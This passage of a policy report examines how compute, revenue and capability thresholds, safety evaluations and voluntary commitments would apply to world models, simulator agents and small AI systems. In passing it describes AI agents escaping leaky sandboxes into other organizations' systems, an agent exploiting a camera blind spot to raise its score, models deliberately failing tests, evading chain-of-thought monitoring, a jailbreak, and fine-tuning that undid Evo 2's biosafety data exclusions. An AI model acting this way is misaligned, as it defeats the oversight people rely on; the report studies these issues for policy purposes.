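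The instructions for the review leave the department room to recommend broader definitions. It must ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development, but the law doesn't require it to define that frontier by compute. A capability test would cover Case 2. For large developers, the stated aim is to cover "well-resourced" companies. The department could reasonably conclude that a company with a billion dollars in the bank is well resourced, and recommend counting money raised or spent on computing as well as revenue. That change alone would subject the startup with the large world model to the duties California reserves for large developers, including the safety framework, and to the state's civil penalties.

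However, the department must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute meets all three criteria much better than capability does.

The review may also be meant to keep the law from covering more developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes it as a remedy for "scope creep", in which cheaper computing pushes more developers over the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss newer models that are just as powerful while still catching older, inefficient ones. At that rate, which is slower than the nine-month doubling mentioned earlier, ordinary progress would take about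 14 years to produce Case 2, but only about three years to reduce the compute needed for a given capability from 4 × 10^26 FLOP to below the threshold.

The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. Since new California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, a better definition would probably not apply before 2028. The legislature knew it was leaving a gap, since one of SB 53's opening findings says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". New York and Illinois will also publish annual reports that can recommend updates, but the first are due in 2028 and 2029.

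### A federal test that nobody can read

The federal approach is based on capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not mention training compute, revenue or language, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing.

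On paper, the order covers the system in Case 2. If that system matches the best models, it can presumably hack about as well as they can, and its low compute and its maker's lack of sales don't matter. Case 3 might be covered if its simulators included computer networks and it had learned to break into them. The world model in Case 1 would almost certainly do badly on any test of cyber skill, and so would one trained with 200 times the compute, even if it could guide a swarm of drones. The order addresses only the danger of hacking, which worried officials in Washington after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

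The framework that officials showed to companies in August appears to differ in scope. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but clearly defines neither term. National security risks could include much more than hacking. But the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. If the maker of Case 2 released it as a free download, as Liquid AI does with several of its models, the framework would not apply. However, officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, as *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the next day.

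A startup would have trouble finding out whether the framework covers it. The administration has not published the text, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". OpenAI probably knows what is meant, but a company building an agent that isn't trained on text might not, because "state-of-the-art" has no obvious meaning for a system with no direct competitors.

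Under the order, developers should be able to ask the government whether a model under development is covered. In September, Axios' sources still didn't know how companies were supposed to do this or who would review the models. Nolan reports that officials want models as close to launch as possible, so a research lab with no launch planned would never reach the point at which officials want to see its models.

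The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs voluntary tests of models before release, and the James Madison Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part since 2024. A lab pursuing another approach could ask to join them, but no law requires it to.

### Export controls against a single model

The government has also acted without waiting for companies to volunteer. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

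Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner says that the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to anyone who declines to take part. A White House official denied that the government approves releases by private companies, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Conner's argument is more convincing for the leading companies, since OpenAI said publicly that it had changed its launch because the government asked.

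The legal basis for the threat is weak. According to Just Security, the June order cites no statute that would allow a permit system, and courts would probably block one run without statutory authority. Export law is also a strained fit, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Under one possible theory, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. But a model's future outputs don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to them is not a release. The department could instead have put the model itself on its control list, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the parameters of a trained model.

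Export controls hurt Anthropic because it had customers to lose, so they might put less pressure on an alternative-paradigm startup with no product. Such a startup could still be in serious trouble if many of its researchers were foreign nationals and could no longer work on the model. The controls would have little direct reach over models that AMI trains in Paris.

### Would officials notice in time?

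Once officials are worried, they can act faster case by case than by changing a general rule. The Commerce Department did not need a FLOP count, a revenue figure or a finding that Fable was general-purpose to restrict it, and it could have restricted a world model just as quickly. California would need a year or more to change its definition. No threshold now in force would cover the model in Case 2, so an American government could act quickly only by making a decision about that one model.

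But someone has to alert officials to a problem first. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials apparently acted in June because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Transformer adds that the decision wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Amazon could report the problem because the model had already been released. An unreleased agent at a startup has no outside users to find its flaws, and both models involved in these events came from companies that federal officials were already watching closely.

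A fixed threshold is slow to change, but it applies early. The startup with the large world model has state duties from its first day of training, perhaps months before anyone outside the company has seen the model, whereas the federal action against Anthropic came after release. A lab that spends little and attracts little attention could escape both the threshold and federal action.

Some of the federal secrecy is defensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them or to fail them on purpose, and attackers would learn what officials consider dangerous. That argument supports hiding the test questions, but not which kinds of model the framework covers or whom a startup should call. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the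 voluntary framework.

The administration has nevertheless resisted publishing the framework. In September it gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for them, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In October the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who has access to it, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

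Secrecy about the review framework hurts unconventional labs more than the leaders. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. They can plan a launch around the review, while a startup that wants to cooperate has to guess at what is required, and one that would rather not can honestly say that nobody has told it its model is covered.

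Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. California published its 10^26 threshold, so researchers could show that it misses Case 2. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, public or classified, should be only a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and updates as the technology changes. If the benchmark is classified, outside experts can't judge whether it suits an unusual model, or whether officials could run it on a system that takes no typed instructions.

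## Would tests designed for language models detect danger in other kinds of system?

Today's safety tests would probably work on Case 2, the small language model, because it answers typed questions like any chatbot. Most of them could not be run on Case 1, the world model, or Case 3, the simulator agent. The safety frameworks behind the tests are more adaptable, since the leading companies mostly define danger by what a model could bring about, and testers could build new tests for the same dangers. But each unusual system would need its own tests, and somebody would first have to guess which dangerous capabilities it might have.

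### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable or cause severe harm. It starts from a threat scenario, a plausible account of how that harm could happen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common scenarios were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers roughly the same three. A model reaches its "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

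Testers can't let a novice make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use safer tasks instead. In early 2025, Anthropic ran "uplift trials" on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which measure how much a model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen and answer questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems.

A model may score low only because testers prompted it poorly, so they also try to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers give the model extra computing time and scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work in steps) to try to match what other people are likely to build with it after its release.

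The score then needs something to compare it with, such as an earlier model or a person. METR's time-horizon tests use people. METR has skilled humans do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a horizon of one hour and b is 1, it succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in late 2025, and newer models have well exceeded that.

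Finally, the company compares the results with a threshold that triggers safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun rewriting its framework, according to an August report, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model improves a lot before the next assessment.

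### Where the tests depend on language

The tasks are the part of these tests that most obviously depends on language. In Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, a model has a low weapons risk if it doesn't respond to queries about attacks, or responds only with public information. Any system that can't respond to queries would get this rating, including Case 1. LAB-Bench and trials in which novices ask for advice have the same problem.

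Elicitation is harder still. A tester can give an LLM a new task by typing a new instruction, but Case 3 pursues whatever its training rewarded. To find out whether an agent that learned to run warehouses could break into a computer network, the tester would have to build a simulated network, define a score for getting in and train the agent further. If the extra training took 1% of the agent's original compute, it would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or between ten and eleven weeks on 100 A100 chips at full rated speed.

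It would then be unclear whether the testers had found an ability or created one. For safety, it may be more useful to know how much extra training the ability required. If 1% more training makes a warehouse agent competent at hacking, anyone who steals the agent can do the same.

Human comparisons would still work for some of Case 3's tasks. METR's method needs tasks that people can do and be timed on. A person can steer a simulated forklift, but nobody can direct 500 robots at once, so that task would have no human time. Case 1 has no human baseline because nobody predicts video patch by patch. A tester could instead compare two planners that are identical except for the world model they use. If a drone finished an obstacle course in 20% of trials with an older world model and 70% with Case 1, the difference would be a kind of uplift.

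Testers would also lose a source of evidence. Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of a harmful plan. Google says it may add such monitoring as a safeguard for risky internal uses. Case 3 produces no written reasoning. But a planner that uses Case 1 chooses among predicted videos, so an inspector could watch the one it chose. That wouldn't work with LeCun's joint-embedding design, because its predictions are lists of numbers.

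A more basic difficulty is that a world model may be harmless until someone connects it to another system. Bariach (2026), in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, distinguishes between a model, which makes predictions or generates outputs, and an agent, which uses models to act. A world model can be the part of an agent used for planning, or a virtual environment in which agents train. In either case, a test of the world model alone would show how well it predicts, but not what an agent could do with it.

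LLM developers have a milder version of this problem, because an LLM also becomes more dangerous when it gets tools. A tester can often connect an LLM to tools with some code, but a proper test of Case 1 might need a robot, a laboratory or a very good simulator. The startup that made the model might not have any of these. Its customers might, but they haven't promised to test for catastrophic risks.

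Google builds both language models and world models, and its framework is clearer about language models. It defines frontier models partly by "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities" that come near or exceed those of Google's other models. The Genie world models would probably fall short of that if they are compared with Google's Gemini language models. Google says it may also check whether models that are not at the frontier need a full assessment, so it could examine an unusual model but is not obliged to.

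### Which dangers could these systems contribute to?

The three leading companies' frameworks list similar dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. OpenAI and Google both have a threshold for cyberattacks. Google also has one for manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

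| Danger | Case 1: world model | Case 3: simulator agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help a robot do laboratory work | Possible if it trained in laboratory simulators |
| Cyberattacks | Very little | Possible if it trained on simulated networks |
| Automated AI research | Could provide virtual worlds for training agents | Possible if it learned research tasks |
| Manipulation | Realistic fake video | Little, unless it learned by dealing with people |
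| Loss of control | Only through an agent that plans with it | Yes, if it is capable and has enough access |

Case 1 learned from video and can't explain any chemistry, so it would contribute manual skill to making weapons. That skill matters because one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology is to complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, once connected to equipment. An LLM with the right knowledge might still need something like Case 1 to work the equipment. Testers who examined the two models separately might find neither dangerous.

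Case 1 fits the manipulation threshold less well. Google asks whether a model can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", as can happen in a conversation. A convincing video of an event that never happened might also change what people believe, but they could watch it without interacting with the model.

Case 3 most directly raises the danger of loss of control. Google watches for models that understand their situation and can get around oversight well enough to undermine human control. An agent could do this without language. It might learn that a warehouse camera has a blind spot and that moving goods there improves its score. Anthropic also asks whether people rely heavily on a system and whether it can reach sensitive assets. Both depend on how people use an agent, not on whether it can talk.

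These lists omit some plausible dangers. METR's table of the threats in all twelve frameworks has no entry for attacks with drones or robots, an obvious worry for a company that sells models for controlling machines. It also has no entry for the use of world models to track people or predict where a crowd will go. NVIDIA's framework has the most room for such dangers, because some of its risk categories depend on a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts.

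Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. This is reasonable for a company that makes LLMs, but a robotics startup that copied the policy would be testing for the danger least related to its product.

The gaps are partly deliberate. The frameworks focus on harms that could kill very large numbers of people, and a better-controlled drone is far less destructive than a new pandemic. Armies also already have many drones without using world models. But a system that coordinated thousands of drones for a small group would change who could carry out a large attack. The frameworks give a very similar reason for concern about novices and biological weapons.

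### Could testers rebuild the tests?

The case for optimism is that most thresholds describe outcomes, so they do not need rewriting when the technology changes. An agent that could break into well-protected systems on its own would meet OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber capability whether it learned from text or in a simulator. Google has a similar threshold for AI research, which evaluators can check without asking the model questions. A model reaches it if people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates.

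Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on a reasoned argument for safety instead of a fixed set of tests. The maker of the agent in Case 3 could write such an argument. It could claim, for example, that the agent has never encountered a computer network, that 1% more training did not teach it to attack one, and that the company guards the parameters well enough to prevent anyone else from trying to teach it.

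This flexibility makes evaluation harder, because it is more difficult to judge whether an argument about an unfamiliar system is good enough than to see that a model failed a fixed test. A negative result from retraining is also weak evidence, since the testers may have built a poor simulator or chosen a poor score. Testers have had years to learn how to get the best performance out of LLMs, but would have no such experience with a new kind of agent.

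### What biology has already shown

Biologists already use powerful models that are not chatbots. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, reads and writes DNA rather than English. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, acknowledges in its framework that there has been less research on evaluating biological design tools, though it considers new safety measures for them critical.

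The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data to make the model bad at working with them. But anyone can download the model and train it further. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues tested whether this would undo the protection. They further trained one copy of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and, for comparison, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

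The model given extra training on human viruses predicted viral sequences not in its training data better than either the original or the comparison model. It also gained a little ability to recognize mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape the immune system, although that virus was not in its extra training data. It scored 0.6 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The protection was therefore not robust, although the extra training restored only a weak ability.

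The study followed nearly every step of an ordinary dangerous-capability evaluation without using typed questions. Its threat scenario was that someone would retrain an open model. It tested sequence prediction and mutation recognition as proxies for more dangerous work, used extra training in place of prompting, and compared the results with those of the other two models. It lacked an agreed threshold at which the developers would have to act.

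Evaluating what such models can create also requires laboratory work. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and got 16 working viruses. They had to make the viruses to find out whether they worked, whereas a computer can mark a multiple-choice test in seconds.

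Experience with biology models is encouraging for Case 1 but less so for Case 3. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA much as an LLM predicts the next token, so researchers could borrow many of the methods used to test LLMs. A world model that predicts video tokens is fairly similar. But an agent that learned by trial and error has no omitted data for testers to put back, and its abilities depend on which simulators it trained in.

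### Testing robots

Safety tests of robot models also exist, but they mostly deal with accidents and bad judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether a robot's action would be acceptable in a given situation. The paper's best method agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time. ASIMOV requires a model that can answer questions posed in words and pictures, so it would not work on Case 3.

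The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind avoided that limitation in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). It adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. The robot's control model could then act inside the predicted video, where a mistake would hurt nobody. The team tested eight versions of the control model on five tasks and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials with real robots. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and the team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour.

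This is a promising way to test something like Case 3, because the tester only has to create a situation and watch what the agent does. It also gives world-model companies a role in safety testing that LLM companies do not have. However, the team looked for hazards such as a robot arm closing on a person's hand, and did not examine whether the control model, or Veo itself, could help someone cause a catastrophe. The simulator is also least reliable in situations unlike its training data, which probably include most disasters.

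### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Some researchers would like to set limits with a single number instead of dozens of tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under this proposal, AI companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

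To calculate perplexity, testers give a model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formulas are:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is calculated from the loss, the prediction error that falls smoothly as developers scale up an LLM.

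Perplexity can be hard to compare even between two LLMs because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 1,000-character passage, each with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this problem, giving both models 0.5.

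There is no such solution for a model that doesn't predict text. Case 1 has a perplexity on video tokens, but a patch of video doesn't correspond to any fixed number of words, so no conversion would show whether it is ahead of or behind GPT-6. Black and colleagues could use perplexity on DNA only because they were comparing versions of the same model on the same sequences. LeCun's joint-embedding design normally gives no probabilities for what comes next. Case 3 assigns probabilities to its own actions, but there is no correct next action to check them against.

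A limit on pre-training perplexity could also be hard to apply to unconventional language models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a company that trains a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing ones. It might be unclear whether the company was dodging the limit or had found a better method. The same question applies to Inception's diffusion models, which refine many tokens together.

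Perplexity has a large advantage over training compute because it would probably detect Case 2, which used very little compute but can do what the best models can. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz says perplexity is better than compute alone because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. However, perplexity would miss Case 2 if the system predicted text only moderately well and owed its ability to later training.

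Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A central objection is that the loss figure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. His figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

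Pachocki himself acknowledged this gap, and it has been wide at OpenAI. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were similar in pre-training despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other sources. Pre-training has improved quickly since then, so perplexity is more informative about the newest LLMs than about those of 2024.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything that crude, but that detecting subtler tricks would require experts to examine the training data and methods.

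His remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. Both effects would favour a company like Ineffable Intelligence, whose systems are meant to learn mostly by reinforcement and might never have a pre-training loss to limit.

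None of these critics rejects perplexity altogether. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. Kaplan wants companies to track three more things: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers could measure the effect on research speed for any kind of system, because it depends on a lab's rate of progress rather than on what its models produce. The other two would need new tests for Cases 1 and 3, because general ability scores mostly come from written tasks and an agent that writes nothing has no chain of thought to monitor.

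## What have these startups themselves promised?

AMI Labs, World Labs and the other labs pursuing alternatives to large language models do not appear on the public lists of companies that have made the main voluntary promises about AI safety. This proves little about the newest labs, since some of the lists are older than the companies. But small companies could also make these promises, as a startup called Magic did. AMI's founder, Yann LeCun, also has a principled reason to take a different approach to safety, because he thinks the kind of system AMI wants to build would be controllable by design.

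### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the Middle East, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government, the companies promised in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that all 16 also said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

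The commitments have no threshold for compute or revenue. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which covers "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and at least match the most advanced ones. A signatory that built Case 2, the small language model, would have to assess it like any other leading model. The commitments would not cover Case 1, the world model, until it became both general and highly capable.

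Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20, and it was still 20 in December 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories kept their promise to publish a framework. Twelve of the 20 had a framework on its list. Six had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. None of the 20 is an alternative-paradigm lab.

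A signatory's promises cover some unconventional research because it happens inside a large company. Google DeepMind makes the Genie world models, and a researcher at Samsung built the puzzle-solving model with 7 million parameters. AMD, unlike its main rival Nvidia, is not a signatory, so its purchase of World Labs did not bring the startup under any such promises.

### The EU Code of Practice

A startup can join the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more easily. Independent experts wrote the Code to give companies a ready-made way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, who must define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

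According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, any company that provides a general-purpose model, or might in future, can sign the Code. There is no deadline, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. A company with no systemic-risk model can still adopt the safety chapter for models it names. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

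AMI could therefore sign before it has a product, but it might have a legal reason not to. A world model that neither takes nor produces text is probably outside the EU's general-purpose rules, and signing would weaken a company's argument that the rules don't apply to it.

Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies had signed the Code at the start, while Meta refused, saying it restricts innovation. An early version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, several of them very small firms. The list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21, after eight names were removed and one added. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

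A company can sign without building a large chatbot. Among the remaining signatories, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI mainly make image generators, and Pleias, a French startup, trains small language models. None of the alternative-paradigm labs has signed.

### How the labs compare

Independent ratings also leave these labs out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, chose companies mainly by how capable their released models were, using rankings from Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of different models. A lab that has released nothing cannot qualify that way.

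The institute made one exception, for DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten best when the institute chose the companies. The institute kept it because of its sustained investment in research toward superintelligence. DeepSeek had appeared in earlier editions, but the same reasoning would justify adding a heavily funded lab with no product. Several of the index's 37 indicators depend on language-model benchmarks, but others, such as whether a company has a good whistleblowing policy, would work just as well for AMI.

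Safe Superintelligence is not among the signatories of the Seoul commitments, although safety is its declared purpose. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then. The company already existed when Magic joined the commitments in February 2025.

The table gives each lab's status on the public lists. "Too new" means that the lab launched around or after the date of the list, so we can't infer anything from its absence.

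| Lab | Seoul commitments (February 2025) | EU Code (open since July 2025) | Framework on METR's list (December 2025) | Published safety tests | Future of Life Institute index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Emulate, Flapping Airplanes, Ineffable Intelligence | Too new | Not listed | Too new | Unclear | Not rated |
| Inception, Liquid AI, Odyssey ML, Sapient Intelligence, World Labs | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear | Not rated |
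| Safe Superintelligence | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear | Not rated |
| Magic | Joined | Not listed | Listed | Promised before release of frontier coding models | Not rated |

A lab that is "not listed" may still have a framework. It could have published one after METR made its list, or it could follow an unpublished internal policy. The column on safety tests is the least certain, because no public list of these tests exists and a company might include a few results in a technical paper. The signatures are more certain, since a company either signed or didn't.

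The missing signatures matter less because the promises are weak. Anthropic got the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, a C+, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Mistral ranked last in the index, although it had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code.

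Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its worries. It also quotes Mistral's reply that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. Liquid AI, which also lets people download its models, could make the same argument.

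Outsiders can still check whether a company keeps even a weak promise. Because the four leaders had written down what they would do, the reviewers could say that those companies had retreated. Nobody could make that complaint about a lab that had never published a commitment.

### A startup that did publish a framework

Magic makes AI models that write computer code. WaytoAGI, a directory of AI companies, describes it as a small group of engineers and researchers with $515 million in funding and 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That funding is about half of what AMI raised in March 2026. At full rated speed, the chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in roughly two weeks.

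Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* lists four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep running, and help with biological weapons. The company promised to develop detailed tests for these with outside experts before it released frontier coding models. It didn't have to build all of the tests until a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems that a company making coding models would probably use anyway.

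This is a sensible design for a small company because the expensive work begins only when a cheap test suggests it is necessary. The policy covers less than those of the largest labs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Magic among the companies that set conditions for halting development, but not among those that set conditions for halting a release or those that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

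Magic's example shows that a company without a large staff can write a framework, but AMI may not be able to copy it. Magic builds language models, so it could borrow its list of dangers and its trigger from other people's work. A company making a world model would have to choose a different trigger, such as how much the model improves a robot's success at unfamiliar tasks. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, which a startup could use as a starting point.

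### Secrecy about products

World-model companies have been reluctant to discuss even their commercial plans. According to ClawBeat's summary of TechCrunch's September report, even Physicl, which supplies the field with data, knew little about how its customers would use that data. AMI had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships.

The startups seem to be keeping quiet because of competition. Begeek's *World models* (2026) describes the silence as strategic, since a startup that named its market too early would invite rivals to copy it or get there first. This is normal for a young company and does not suggest that anyone is hiding a danger.

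Safety is still harder to judge when a startup hasn't said what it plans to build, because outsiders can't tell which tests to ask for. A world model for surgical robots and one for a film studio could share most of their design, but the first would need tests for physical harm and the second would need tests for deceptive video. A startup could solve much of this problem by sharing its plans in confidence with a regulator or an outside tester.

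World Labs has been more open about its technology, describing how Atlas works, what data it takes and what it can do. When it agreed to join AMD, World Labs (2026) said that the two companies wanted to build "widely accessible open models". If they release a capable world model for download, researchers will be able to test it without the company's permission, but people will also be able to misuse it.

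### LeCun's case for safety by design

In October 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about AI wiping out humanity. He also dismissed the summer's incidents in which AI agents got into other organizations' systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he said that the agents did what people had asked them to do and that the "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, "were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents entirely preventable and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

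His positive proposal is older. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun described an agent that plans with a world model. A cost module gives a number to every state that the world model predicts, and lower numbers are better. For a plan that leads through the states s₁ to s_T, the total is:

cost of the plan = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

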